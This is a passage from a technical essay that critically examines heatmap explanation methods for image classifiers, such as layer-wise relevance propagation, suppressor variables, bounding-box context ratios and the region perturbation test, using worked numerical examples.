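The assumption suits their first experiment. They showed a network two handwritten digits side by side and trained it to return 100 if one of them was a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The second digit was always a distractor between 4 and 9, which would neither raise nor lower a perfect detector's output. In a classifier that chooses among ten digits, however, the features of one class are often evidence against another. Suppose our miniature classifier scores the class 8 by $2x_1 + x_2 + x_3$. The 3 gets 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. A signed heatmap shows that the shared strokes supported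 an 8 and the two gaps cancelled that support, while a consistent heatmap has to be blank.

How a rule can avoid negative scores becomes clearer from the reference image it uses. Deep Taylor decomposition measures contributions from an image whose score is zero, called a root point. For pixels with a lowest value $l$ and a highest value $h$, Montavon and colleagues derive the rule

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij} - l\,w_{ij}^{+} - h\,w_{ij}^{-}}{\sum_{i'} \left( x_{i'} w_{i'j} - l\,w_{i'j}^{+} - h\,w_{i'j}^{-} \right)} R_j ,$$

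where $w_{ij}^{+}$ and $w_{ij}^{-}$ are the positive and negative parts of the weight. To find the root point, the rule moves every pixel with a positive weight towards $l$ and every pixel with a negative weight towards $h$. Each of these changes lowers the score, so whatever distinguishes the original image from the root point counts as support.

For the 3 explained as a 9, the rule gives 1.33, 0 and 0.67. It gives the same scores when empty pixels have the value 0, so it solves the coding problem. The gap at the lower left gets a nonzero score because ink there would have counted against a 9. The gap at the upper left can't get one, because that pixel already has its lowest value and keeps it at the root point.

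Two years later, in their tutorial, Montavon and colleagues recommend these positive rules as the default. Because some inputs may contradict the prediction when the classifier is uncertain, they advise switching the hidden layers to LRP-α2β1 "if negative relevance is needed" or if the heatmap is too diffuse. This compromise is reasonable for someone who wants a clean picture of a detected object. But people usually look at a heatmap to find out whether there was contradictory evidence, and the default rules remove that evidence before they can see that they need the other rule.

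LRP-α2β1 gives signed scores, but the size of a negative score can be misleading. For example, if one neuron receives contributions of 10 and −0.1 and another receives 10 and −9, their outputs are 9.9 and 1. If each neuron's relevance equals its output, LRP-0 returns the contributions themselves, while LRP-α2β1 assigns 19.8 and −9.9 to the first neuron's inputs and 2 and −1 to the second's. The contribution of −0.1 gets a score almost ten times as negative as the contribution of −9, because the rule fixes the ratio of total positive to total negative relevance at 2 to −1, whatever the contributions are.

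All the signs can also flip when $f(x)$ is negative. Samek and colleagues assume a positive $f(x)$, but the raw score of a class that the network rejects is often negative. A blank image, (−1, −1, −1), has a score of −2 for the class 9. Only the empty lower-left pixel supports the class, with a contribution of 1. LRP-α2β1 multiplies each pixel's share by the negative starting value, so this pixel gets −4, while the two pixels that count against a 9 get 1.33 and 0.67. Starting the backward pass with 1 instead of $f(x)$ keeps the signs right, but the scores then no longer add up to the output. LRP-0 does not have this problem because its negative denominator cancels the negative score.

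### Prediction difference analysis

One can also find the sign of a pixel's evidence without a backward pass, by comparing the classifier's answer with and without that pixel. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) do this in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, using a method called prediction difference analysis. They don't paint the missing part black or grey. They replace it with many plausible fillings and average the resulting class probabilities:

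$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus i}) = \sum_v p(x_i = v \mid x_{\setminus i})\; p(c \mid x_{\setminus i},\, x_i = v) .$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the image without part $i$, and the sum runs over the possible fillings $v$, weighted by how likely each one is given the rest of the image. This averaging is called marginalisation. The score of the part is then the change in the log odds of the class,

$$\log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x)}{1 - p(c \mid x)} - \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x_{\setminus i})}{1 - p(c \mid x_{\setminus i})} ,$$

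which is positive if the actual content made the class more likely than a typical filling would have. For photographs, Zintgraf and colleagues remove whole square patches, because the neighbours of a single pixel nearly determine its value. They draw the fillings from a normal distribution fitted to the surroundings, and average each pixel's score over all the patches that contain it.

In the miniature example, suppose class 3 has the score $2x_1 - x_2 - x_3$ and a softmax turns the scores for 3, 8 and 9 into probabilities. The image of the 3 then has a 12% probability of being a 9. Ink at the upper left would raise this to 79%. If that pixel is equally likely to be inked or empty, the average is 45%, and the empty pixel gets a score of −2.6. Ink at the lower left would instead lower the probability from 12% to 6%, so the average is 9% and the empty pixel there gets +0.4. The signs match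 the demonstration, and the coding of the pixels doesn't matter because the method never multiplies by a pixel's value.

The size of the score depends on the model that supplies the fillings. If that model assigned ink at the upper left a probability of only 10%, the score there would shrink from −2.6 to −0.8. Like other removal methods, the method gives low scores to two patches that can substitute for each other. It also needs a separate run of the network for every filling of every patch, whereas LRP needs a single backward pass.

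### A negative score for an uninformative input

So far, a negative score has meant that a pixel lowered the output. An input can have a negative score even if it carries no information about the class, so a negative score does not show that a pixel is typical of other classes.

The standard example comes from brain research. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe two measuring channels. The first records a signal of interest $s$ together with a disturbance $d$, such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the disturbance:

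$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = s .$$

The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first to remove the noise. Statisticians call an input like $x_2$ a suppressor variable. With $s = 1$ and $d = 2$, the inputs are 3 and 2, and the contributions are 3 and −2. A heatmap would show the second channel in blue, although its value is unrelated to $s$. With $s = 1$ and $d = -2$, the contributions are −1 and 2, so the uninformative channel seems to be the only evidence in favour, and the channel that contains the signal seems to be evidence against. The sign of the suppressor's score depends only on the sign of the noise.

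A suppressor can also have a positive weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, and the best classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one, with the same sign. The informative channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label and the uninformative one 0.04, but their weighted sum reaches 0.92.

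*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the scores that many methods give in a similar two-input problem. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME (which fits a simple model around one input) and the usual form of SHAP (which averages a feature's effect over combinations of the others) all gave the suppressor a non-zero score, and so did removing features. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) puts LRP in the same group because, it argues, LRP scores reduce to the weights in a linear model. LRP-0 scores actually reduce to weights times inputs, as in the example, but the suppressor still gets a non-zero score.

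A few methods gave the suppressor exactly zero, and they all used statistics of the training data. The simplest is the "activation pattern" of Haufe and colleagues, the covariance of each input with the model's output. If $s$ and $d$ are independent, this is the variance of $s$ for the first channel and zero for the second. But a pattern describes a whole data set and doesn't explain a single decision. For a single input, the choice of reference point can also give the suppressor zero. Measured from zero, the contributions are 3 and −2. Measured from (2, 2), the disturbance that was actually present, they are 1 and 0. According to Wilming and colleagues, Kindermans and colleagues used this idea in an explanation method that estimates the disturbance and takes it as the root point in deep Taylor decomposition. The disturbance is hard to estimate in a photograph because the noise isn't measured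 separately.

Images could easily contain suppressors. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) mentions background regions that show the lighting, which a classifier could use to correct the brightness of the object. *Feature salience* (2026) describes a watermark that is unrelated to the class but covers part of the object. A model may learn to subtract the watermark, and a heatmap may then mark it as important. This would look like shortcut learning, where a model recognises a class by its watermark, even though the model is only removing the watermark's interference with the object.

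Whether the −2 is an error depends on what a heatmap is for. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes influence on the model's decision from a statistical relation to the target, and argues that only features with such a relation should count as important. Samek and colleagues want to show which pixels the classifier uses, and by that standard the suppressor's score is correct, because setting $x_2$ to zero would change the output from 1 to 3. Both standards are coherent, but the word "evidence" in the criterion does not distinguish between them. A negative LRP-0 score in a linear model means that the input lowered this model's output compared with setting that input to zero, but it does not show that the input counts against the class.

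Even methods that produce signed evidence can disagree about the sign. Suppose $s$ is 1 or −1 equally often and $d$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. Given only $x_1 = 3$, the probability that $s = 1$ is 82%, because a disturbance of 2 is more likely than one of 4. Given $x_2 = 2$ as well, the probability is 100%. Prediction difference analysis, applied to a classifier that knows these probabilities, would therefore give the second channel a positive score, whereas LRP-0 gives it −2.

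Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show the same problem with a medical example. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, so the glucose value reflects both the disease and the meal. In their model, a glucose value of 130 alone implies an 18% probability of diabetes. After a very large breakfast the probability is close to zero, since the meal explains the glucose, and after a very small one it is 99%. A Shapley value, which averages how much the prediction changes when one learns a feature before or after the others, is therefore negative for a large breakfast. A naive reader could wrongly conclude that one big breakfast protects against diabetes.

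Martin and Haufe's remedy is to treat the other features as if someone had set them by hand instead of observing them. If a doctor fixed the glucose value by an infusion, the breakfast would reveal nothing about diabetes, so its revised score is zero. This method requires a diagram of what causes what. They stress that the scores can't replace the diagram, since some features have negative scores because they really do lower the target. The diagram is obvious for breakfast and glucose, but it is hard to see how anyone would get one for the pixels of a photograph.

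Scoring each feature by its own relation to the target would also eliminate suppressors, but it would miss features that matter only in combination. For example, if the target is 1 when two fair coin flips differ and 0 when they match, neither flip alone helps predict it, but together they determine it. Martin and Haufe instead use the product of two coin flips coded as 0 and 1, which doesn't quite fit because learning that one flip is 1 raises the expected product from ¼ to ½.

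### Evidence for a 9 rather than what?

In the demonstration, the gap at the lower left supports the class 9. It is a reason to prefer 9 to 8, but not to 3, the correct class, because a 3 has the same gap. The usual heatmap doesn't show which alternative the evidence counts against because it explains the score of only one class. *What is relevant in a text document?* describes this as the normal procedure for LRP, which redistributes the score of each possible class separately. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* likewise starts from a class's own score, after removing the softmax layer that makes each class's output depend on the other classes' scores.

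One can instead explain the difference between two scores. With a softmax output, this difference has a direct meaning, because the normalising sum cancels:

$$f_a(x) - f_b(x) = \ln \frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(b \mid x)} .$$

For the image of the 3, gradient × input gives the following scores.

| Target | Value | Shared strokes | Upper-left gap | Lower-left gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
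| Score for 9 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Score for 8 | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Score for 9 minus score for 3 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Score for 9 minus score for 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The shared strokes support every class equally, so they cancel in both differences. Only the upper-left gap separates 9 from 3, and only the lower-left gap separates 9 from 8. The sign of a contribution can also reverse when scores are subtracted. If the shared strokes had a weight of 3 for the class 3, they would still contribute 2 to the score for 9, but −1 to the score for 9 minus the score for 3.

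The sign is easier to interpret in a task with two classes, because there is only one alternative. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses such tasks and treats blue regions in tissue images as contradicting the class. With ten digits or a thousand kinds of object, evidence against one class doesn't show which other class it supports.

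With LRP-0, subtracting two heatmaps gives the same result as explaining the difference directly, but with LRP-α1β0 it doesn't. The LRP-α1β0 heatmaps for 3 and 9 are (2, 1, 1) and (1.33, 0, 0.67), and subtracting the second from the first gives (0.67, 1, 0.33). If we instead add an output neuron that computes $f_3 - f_9$, its only non-zero contribution is 2, from the upper-left gap, and the heatmap is (0, 2, 0). Both results sum to 2, but only the second correctly assigns zero to the shared strokes, which contribute equally to both classes.

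## Aggregability and relevance inside and outside the bounding box

Answering questions about a classifier often requires adding up pixel scores over a region or combining the heatmaps of many images. Two such questions are how much of a score for "boat" comes from the water and whether a classifier relies on the background in photographs of boats generally. Samek and colleagues therefore require as their fifth property that scores keep their meaning when aggregated, and they argue that this takes a meaningful normalisation. In their example of a failure, one heatmap in a data set has values ten times as large as the others and so dominates the result.

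Suppose a classifier scores two photographs of boats 10 and 2. In the first heatmap, 8 units of relevance lie inside the boat's bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle around it, and 2 lie outside. In the second heatmap, 0.5 lie inside and 1.5 outside. One can pool the relevance of both images and compute the share inside the boxes, or compute the share for each image and average the two shares.

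| Heatmaps | Pooled share inside | Average of the two shares |
|---|---|---|
| As given | 71% | 52.5% |
| Second heatmap multiplied by 100 | 28% | 52.5% |

The lower row shows the failure that Samek and colleagues have in mind. Requiring every heatmap to add up to its image's score prevents this, because the second heatmap must then sum to 2, not 200. But the requirement doesn't determine whether to use 71% or 52.5%. Pooling weights each image by its score, so the first photograph counts five times as much as the second. Pooling is suitable for finding where relevance lies across the whole collection, while the average share describes a typical photograph. Rescaling a heatmap doesn't change the average share, so averaging doesn't need a fixed total.

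The two answers agree if all images have the same score. Montavon and colleagues note that the fixed target of 100 in their deep Taylor experiment with pairs of digits forces the network to assign about the same amount of relevance to every positive example. Ordinary classifiers have no such target, and their scores vary from image to image.

### Conservation and the relation to the output

The sixth property is an explicit mathematical relation between the heatmap and the classifier's output, which makes it possible to interpret the scores. For LRP, Samek and colleagues justify both properties by conservation: the pixel scores add up to $f(x)$. If one divides an image into regions $\mathcal{P}$ that don't overlap, the regional sums add up to $f(x)$ as well:

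$$R_{\mathcal{P}} = \sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} R_p, \qquad \sum_{\mathcal{P}} R_{\mathcal{P}} = f(x).$$

A region with 8 of 10 units then accounts for 80% of the score. In their tutorial, Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, where the current that enters at one end must come out at the others. Each neuron must likewise pass on exactly what it receives. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have a related property, completeness, which means that their attributions sum to the difference between the input's score and a reference input's score.

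A method, such as the gradient, can have an explicit relation to the output without satisfying conservation. Samek and colleagues argue that deconvolution's relation to the output cannot be expressed analytically, because the method discards negative signals and does not normalise the signal at each layer, so a few large values may determine the heatmap.

This claim is too strong for networks without pooling layers. In these networks, a deconvolution heatmap with a positive score is $f(x)$ times a fixed pattern (see the formula for the rotated digits), so its total is $f(x)$ times a constant. For the linear classifier $4x_1 + x_2$ and the image (0, 3), deconvolution assigns 12 to pixel 1 and 3 to pixel 2, which add up to five times the score of 3. Dividing by 5 would make the method conservative for every image with a positive score. But pixel 1 would always receive 80% of the relevance,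 even when its value is zero, so sums over regions would be useless despite the correct normalisation.

### Two verdicts on sensitivity analysis

According to the journal paper, sensitivity analysis does not permit aggregation. In a table of methods in the tutorial by Montavon, Samek and Müller, published the same year, sensitivity analysis does allow "pooling", or adding up scores over groups of pixels, and only deconvolution and guided backpropagation do not. Two of the methods in the comparison therefore fail this criterion according to the journal paper, but only one fails according to the tutorial.

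Part of the disagreement arises because only the tutorial squares the derivatives. In the three-pixel network from the introduction, the squared scores are 16, 1 and 1. They add up to 18, the squared length of the gradient, and pixel 1 accounts for 89% of the sum. Without squaring, the scores are 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 6, whereas the length of the gradient is 4.2.

However, the sum of 6 also has a meaning. If every pixel may change by at most 0.01, the score can rise by at most 0.06, as long as no neuron switches on or off. One can therefore add up sensitivities within an image under both definitions, but the sum measures sensitivity, not contribution.

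The journal paper's objection is stronger for sums over several images. If we dim the three-pixel image to a tenth of its brightness, the same neurons stay active and the derivatives don't change, so their squares still sum to 18. But $f(x)$ falls from 4 to 0.4, and the LRP-0 total falls with it. In a pooled sum, the dim copy would count as much as the original under sensitivity analysis but only a tenth as much under LRP-0, whose weighting alone reflects how strongly the classifier detected the class.

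So the tutorial's conclusion is right for regions of one image, and the journal paper's for data sets. Montavon and colleagues had stated the limit more exactly in the deep Taylor paper, treating only the relative sizes of sensitivity scores as meaningful. One can still average these relative sizes over a data set by first dividing each heatmap by its total.

### Boats, chairs and their surroundings

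Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, used regional sums to measure how much two image classifiers rely on context. The older one describes many small patches of an image by the strength and direction of their edges, condenses these descriptions into one long list of numbers, the Fisher vector, and applies a linear classifier to it. The newer one is a neural network pretrained on ImageNet. They tested both on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs in which objects from 20 classes are marked with bounding boxes. When they fine-tuned the network, they didn't use the boxes to crop the images to the objects, so that it could learn from the surroundings.

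Their measure compares the average relevance of a pixel outside the box with that of a pixel inside:

$$\mu = \frac{\frac{1}{|P_\text{out}|} \sum_{q \in P_\text{out}} R_q}{\frac{1}{|P_\text{in}|} \sum_{p \in P_\text{in}} R_p} .$$

Here $|P_\text{out}|$ and $|P_\text{in}|$ are the numbers of pixels outside and inside the bounding box. A ratio of 0 means the outside has no net relevance, and a ratio of 1 means pixels inside and outside have the same average relevance.

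| Class | Fisher vector | Neural network | Class | Fisher vector | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 1.08 | 0.28 | Bottle | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Aeroplane | 0.70 | 0.09 | Cat | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Bird | 0.61 | 0.17 | TV monitor | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Sofa | 0.58 | 0.61 | Dog | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Chair | 0.55 | 0.68 | Person | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Potted plant | 0.55 | 0.37 | Bus | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Dining table | 0.49 | 0.50 | Motorbike | 0.25 | 0.24 |
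| Horse | 0.40 | 0.28 | Sheep | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Cow | 0.38 | 0.22 | Bicycle | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Train | 0.38 | 0.41 | Car | 0.17 | 0.21 |

The Fisher vector classifier has its highest ratios for boats and aeroplanes, where water and sky are good clues. Chairs, sofas, dining tables and potted plants also have high ratios, which Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute to their shared indoor scenes. Streets are less useful for recognising a bicycle, car or motorbike, because all three appear on them. For sheep, the Fisher vector classifier responds to the texture of the wool, which lies inside the box, while the neural network responds more to the animal's outline.

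Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that neural networks base their decision on the object and ignore its context, but the ratios support a weaker claim. The average over the 20 classes is 0.43 for the Fisher vector classifier and 0.30 for the network, but boats, aeroplanes and birds account for about three quarters of the difference. The network has the higher ratio in eight classes, and its ratio of 0.68 for chairs is too high to say that it ignores the context.

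The total relevance outside the box can also be large even when the ratio is low, because the outside usually has more pixels. If a boat's box covers a fifth of the photograph, the network's ratio of 0.28 means 53% of the relevance lies outside the box. For the Fisher vector classifier, the figure would be 81%.

The choice between pooling and averaging matters even more for this ratio than for shares. Of the two photographs, one has relevance of 8 inside the box and 2 outside, and the other has 0.5 inside and 1.5 outside. If each box covers a fifth of the image, the individual ratios are 0.06 and 0.75, which average 0.41, but pooling the relevance first gives 0.10. Lapuschkin and colleagues define the ratio for a single heatmap and report one value per class without specifying how they combined the images.

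The boxes are also imprecise. Lapuschkin and colleagues note that the box around a slim aeroplane photographed at an angle contains a lot of sky, which then counts as part of the object. They also compared three networks on ImageNet and found that GoogleNet, the deepest and most accurate, used the least context. All the ratios were higher on ImageNet than on PASCAL VOC, which they attribute to ImageNet's boxes, many of which cover much less of the object. Differences in the ratios between data sets can therefore reflect how the boxes were drawn.

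A further problem affects only the Fisher vector classifier, whose heatmaps trace relevance back to patches and then spread each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels. If a patch lies half inside the box, half of its relevance lands outside, even if the classifier responded only to the edge of the object. This makes the split between inside and outside the box inaccurate without changing the total relevance.

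Bach, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth*, reduced this blur. The description of each patch records edges separately in a grid of 4 by 4 cells, so they could assign relevance to each cell and make the heatmaps 16 times as fine. For one photograph of a chair, the finer heatmap made it easier to see that the Fisher vector classifier mostly used the chair itself. They compared heatmaps by eye and did not recompute the ratios, so it is unclear how much of the 0.55 for chairs comes from blur. Blur is a less plausible explanation for the 1.08 for boats, since it tends to pull the ratio towards 1.

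### The copyright tag on the horses

The two classifiers recognise horses almost equally well, with an average precision of 80.5% for the Fisher vector and 81.6% for the neural network. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks images of a class above all others. But in one photograph, the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap put almost all the relevance in the bottom left corner, where Lapuschkin and colleagues found a copyright tag. When they removed the tag, the Fisher vector heatmap changed completely, while the network's hardly changed. The photograph was not an isolated case, since the average heatmap for the class also had high scores in that corner.

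Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, report that about a fifth of the horse images carry such a tag. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". This test is better evidence than the heatmap alone because it shows that the tag directly affects the prediction.

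The bounding-box ratio gave little indication of this. The ratio for horses is 0.40, only the eighth highest for the Fisher vector classifier. A class average of 0.40 could arise if the images with a tag had a ratio of 1 and the others 0.25. It could also arise if the classifier used a moderate amount of background in every image, so the average alone isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

Average heatmaps preserve the location of the relevance, but they work only if the same thing appears in the same place in many images, such as a tag in the corner or water at the bottom of a photograph. For the boats, Lapuschkin and colleagues averaged only the heatmaps of landscape-format photographs. If a tag appeared in a different place each time, its relevance would spread thinly over the whole average.

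The 2019 paper offers a better tool, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups heatmaps instead of averaging them. It computes an LRP heatmap for every image of a class, shrinks the heatmaps to a common size, and clusters similar ones. The clustering algorithm also indicates how clearly the groups are separated, so researchers can inspect a few distinct groups instead of thousands of heatmaps.

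SpRAy found that the Fisher vector classifier recognises horses in four ways: by the horse and rider, by hurdles and other riding equipment, by a tag in portrait images and by a tag in landscape images. The tag probably forms two groups because shrinking both formats to one shape moves it to different positions. SpRAy, like averaging, therefore depends on where things are in the image.

SpRAy also revealed an unknown flaw in a neural network. Some aeroplane images had been padded at the borders because the network accepts only square inputs. The padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they looked through heatmaps of all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirms the finding. In the 2016 study, aeroplanes had the lowest ratio of any class, 0.09, in a similarly fine-tuned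 network, so a low class average does not rule out such a strategy.

Heatmaps can also be combined over time. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this for a network learning Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. They tracked the relevance of the ball, the paddle and the tunnel that skilled players dig through the bricks, and found that the network focused first on controlling the ball and later on the corners where it dug tunnels. For each object, they divided the mean relevance of its pixels by the mean relevance of the whole frame. Like the bounding-box ratio, this quotient cancels the scale of the heatmap. Both studies cite conservation as the basis for adding up scores, but their main measures would work just as well if each heatmap were multiplied by an arbitrary positive number.

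### What a correct total leaves open

Conservation does little to constrain where the relevance goes. In the deep Taylor paper, Montavon and colleagues describe two extreme methods that conserve relevance for every image. One spreads $f(x)$ evenly over all pixels, and the other assigns all of it to the first pixel. In the bounding-box study, the even heatmap would always have a ratio of 1, and the single-pixel heatmap would put all its relevance outside the box unless the box included that pixel.

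LRP partly excludes such heatmaps because it requires conservation at every neuron. It redistributes each neuron's relevance only to that neuron's inputs, so relevance can't move from a boat in the middle to an unconnected pixel in the corner. But conservation doesn't determine how the relevance is divided among those inputs. Suppose a neuron has the inputs 1 and 5 with the weights 3 and 1, and its output and relevance are both 8. LRP-0 assigns the inputs relevances of 3 and 5. The $w^2$-rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, assigns 7.2 and 0.8. The "flat" rule assigns 4 to each. If only the first input lies inside the box, the share of relevance inside is 38%, 90% or 50%, respectively.

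The black background in the video games has the value zero and would have received no relevance under the usual rules, so Lapuschkin and colleagues used the $w^2$-rule in the lowest layer. This rule gave some of the relevance to black pixels without changing the total.

The stabilising constant ε in LRP-ε absorbs a larger share of the relevance from neurons with small sums. For example, if a neuron inside the box has a sum of 100, a neuron outside has a sum of 1, and each has a relevance of 5, then with ε = 100 the inside neuron passes on 2.5 and the outside neuron 0.05. The total falls from 10 to 2.55, and the share inside rises from 50% to 98%. Bach and colleagues used ε = 100 for the Fisher vector classifier because contributions of both signs could otherwise destabilise the division. The bounding-box study used the same value. Whether it distorted the ratios depends on the size of the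 sums inside that classifier.

Stabilisers can even increase the total relevance. If the neurons with sums of 100 and 1 have relevances of 5 and −4, then ε = 1 shrinks these to 4.95 and −2, and their total rises from 1 to 2.95.

The same research group has treated biases in three ways. Samek and colleagues leave the bias out of the denominator, Bach and colleagues' 2016 paper includes it, and the bounding-box study divides the bias of the final linear classifier evenly among the classifier's inputs. The table applies these treatments to a neuron that receives contributions of 3 from inside the box and 1 from outside, and has a bias of −2, so its output is 2.

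| Treatment of the bias | Inside | Outside | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the denominator | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Included in the denominator | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Divided evenly among the inputs | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If the denominator includes the bias, the inputs receive 4 and the bias receives −2, so the pixel scores no longer add up to the output. The other two treatments conserve relevance but differ in whether they attribute any of it to pixels outside the bounding box.

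If a neuron has no negative contributions, LRP-α2β1 divides zero by zero. Bach and colleagues treat 0/0 as 0 in the general LRP rule. If LRP-α2β1 does the same, such a neuron with a relevance of 5 passes on 10, because nothing offsets the doubled positive share. If this happens in three successive layers, the relevance grows eightfold. A neuron with only negative contributions can still be active if it has a large positive bias, and it would pass on −5 instead of 5.

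An implementation can avoid the doubling by using α = 1 and β = 0 wherever negative contributions are missing. In a large network, most neurons probably have active inputs of both signs, so the error should be rare. It is more likely in blank parts of an image, where few inputs are active. It would then inflate the relevance of the background.

Positive and negative scores within a region can cancel, so the region's sum can hide most of its relevance even when the total is exactly conserved. For example, if a box contains scores of 10 and −8, and an equally large area outside it contains a single score of 1, the sums are 2 and 1, and the ratio of outside to inside is 0.5. If we count only positive scores, the ratio is 0.1. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe their measure as one of positive relevance, but their formula sums all scores. Negative scores can also push a region's share outside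 the range from 0 to 100%. With 12 units inside and −2 outside, the inside holds 120% of a total score of 10. LRP-α1β0 avoids this for positive outputs because it produces no negative scores. With a signed rule, one can report each region's positive and negative sums separately, which in the first example gives 10 and −8 inside and 1 and 0 outside.

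## The region perturbation test

A useless method, such as one that spreads $f(x)$ evenly over all pixels, can meet several of the criteria, so meeting them does not show that a heatmap ranks pixels correctly. Samek and colleagues tested pixel ranking separately.

Their test extends the flipping of digit pixels in the first LRP paper to colour photographs. The experimenter divides an image into small regions and ranks them by their heatmap scores. She destroys the top-ranked region, records the classifier's score, then destroys the next region as well, and so on. If the heatmap has found the pixels that the classifier relies on, the score should fall quickly. With $x^{(k)}$ for the image after $k$ steps, the result is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

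$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right) \right\rangle .$$

Here $L$ is the number of steps, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. A higher AOPC is better. Many researchers call the procedure pixel-flipping. Some, as in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025), instead report the area under the curve, for which lower is better.

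The three-pixel network from the introduction is small enough to try every order of destroying the pixels. Its image is (2, 1, 3), with a score of 4. Each pixel is a region, and destroying it means setting it to zero.

| Order of removal | Score after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, −2, −3, 0 | 4.25 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 4, −2, 3, 0 | 2.75 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 4, 5, −3, 0 | 2.50 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 4, 6, 3, 0 | 0.75 |
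| 2, 3, 1 | 4, 5, 8, 0 | −0.25 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 4, 6, 8, 0 | −0.50 |

In the first row, the score drops by 0, 6, 7 and 4, which averages 4.25. The heatmaps of LRP-0 (8, −1, −3), LRP-ε and LRP-α2β1 all give this order. Deconvolution (16, 8, 0) also gets 4.25, although its pixel scores add up to 24 instead of 4 and it marks no negative evidence. Sensitivity analysis (4, 1, 1) and LRP-α1β0 (4, 0, 0) both have a tie between pixels 2 and 3, and breaking it at random gives 3.5 on average. A random order averages 1.58.

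### The 2017 experiment

Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of three collections. A network trained on the scene collection MIT Places classified images from MIT Places and from SUN397, a second collection of scenes. A network trained on ImageNet classified photographs from ILSVRC2012, the 2012 edition of the ImageNet contest. The regions were squares of 9 by 9 pixels, and they replaced every pixel in a square with a random colour. They did this to the first 100 squares, which cover 15.7% of the image, and repeated the process ten times to average out the effect of the random colours. This produced about five million altered images for each combination of heatmap method and collection.

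LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections. Deconvolution came second, well above a random order. Sensitivity analysis beat the random order on MIT Places, at least in the early steps, but fell below it on SUN397. Samek and colleagues attribute this to the network not having been trained on SUN397 images, so that training had not properly shaped the function whose derivatives the method uses. The heatmap methods gained much more over a random order on ILSVRC2012 than on the two scene collections, because cluttered scenes contain evidence almost everywhere, while the background of an object matters less.

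An appendix repeats the test with squares of 1, 3, 5 and 19 pixels a side. LRP-ε did best at every size, but deconvolution beat sensitivity analysis only with the large squares, 9 and 19 pixels wide. Samek and colleagues note that deconvolution heatmaps often look like the network's filters, which are 11 pixels wide. Destroying a square of about that size wipes out a filter's response, while destroying a single pixel hardly affects it. If the main experiment had used 5-pixel squares, deconvolution would have come last of the three methods, so its second place depends on the region size.

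The differences between LRP rules don't follow the criteria either. LRP-ε did slightly better than LRP-α2β1, although only LRP-α2β1 conserves relevance exactly. Within LRP-ε, ε = 100 did much better than ε = 0.01, although the larger constant absorbs far more of the relevance. In the appendix, ε = 1 beat the larger and smaller values. Samek and colleagues expect the two families of rules to perform about equally well with tuned parameters. They attribute LRP's lead over deconvolution to its signs and its proper normalisation, but if exact conservation improved the ranking, ε = 0.01 should have beaten ε = 100.

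### What the order of the scores leaves out

Multiplying all scores by 100 or adding 1,000 to each of them doesn't change the order of the regions, so the AOPC stays the same. Samek and colleagues can therefore fairly claim that the test does not favour LRP for conserving relevance. However, this also means that LRP's better result is not evidence that conservation is desirable.

The test gives only indirect evidence about signs. A method without signs may rank strong evidence against the class near the top. Destroying that evidence raises the score and lowers the AOPC, so a signed method can do better. But 100 steps reach only about a sixth of the image, so the test rarely reaches the regions that a signed heatmap ranks last and can't show whether their scores should be negative or merely small.

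The region perturbation test does not measure continuity, because it does not involve comparing the heatmaps of two similar images. It also does not measure how much a heatmap depends on the class, since Samek and colleagues explained only the class the network had predicted. In most photographs, a method that simply marks the main object would do well. This may be why guided backpropagation did well in the perturbation tests by Binder and colleagues, even though its heatmaps depend so little on the class.

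### File size as a measure of complexity

A second measure is the size of the compressed heatmap file, which is computed without the classifier. Sparse heatmaps score better on it. In the preprint, Samek and colleagues list the average sizes in kilobytes.

| Collection and format | Sensitivity analysis | Deconvolution | LRP-α2β1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397, PNG | 183 | 166 | 154 |
| ILSVRC2012, PNG | 177 | 164 | 154 |
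| MIT Places, PNG | 183 | 167 | 155 |
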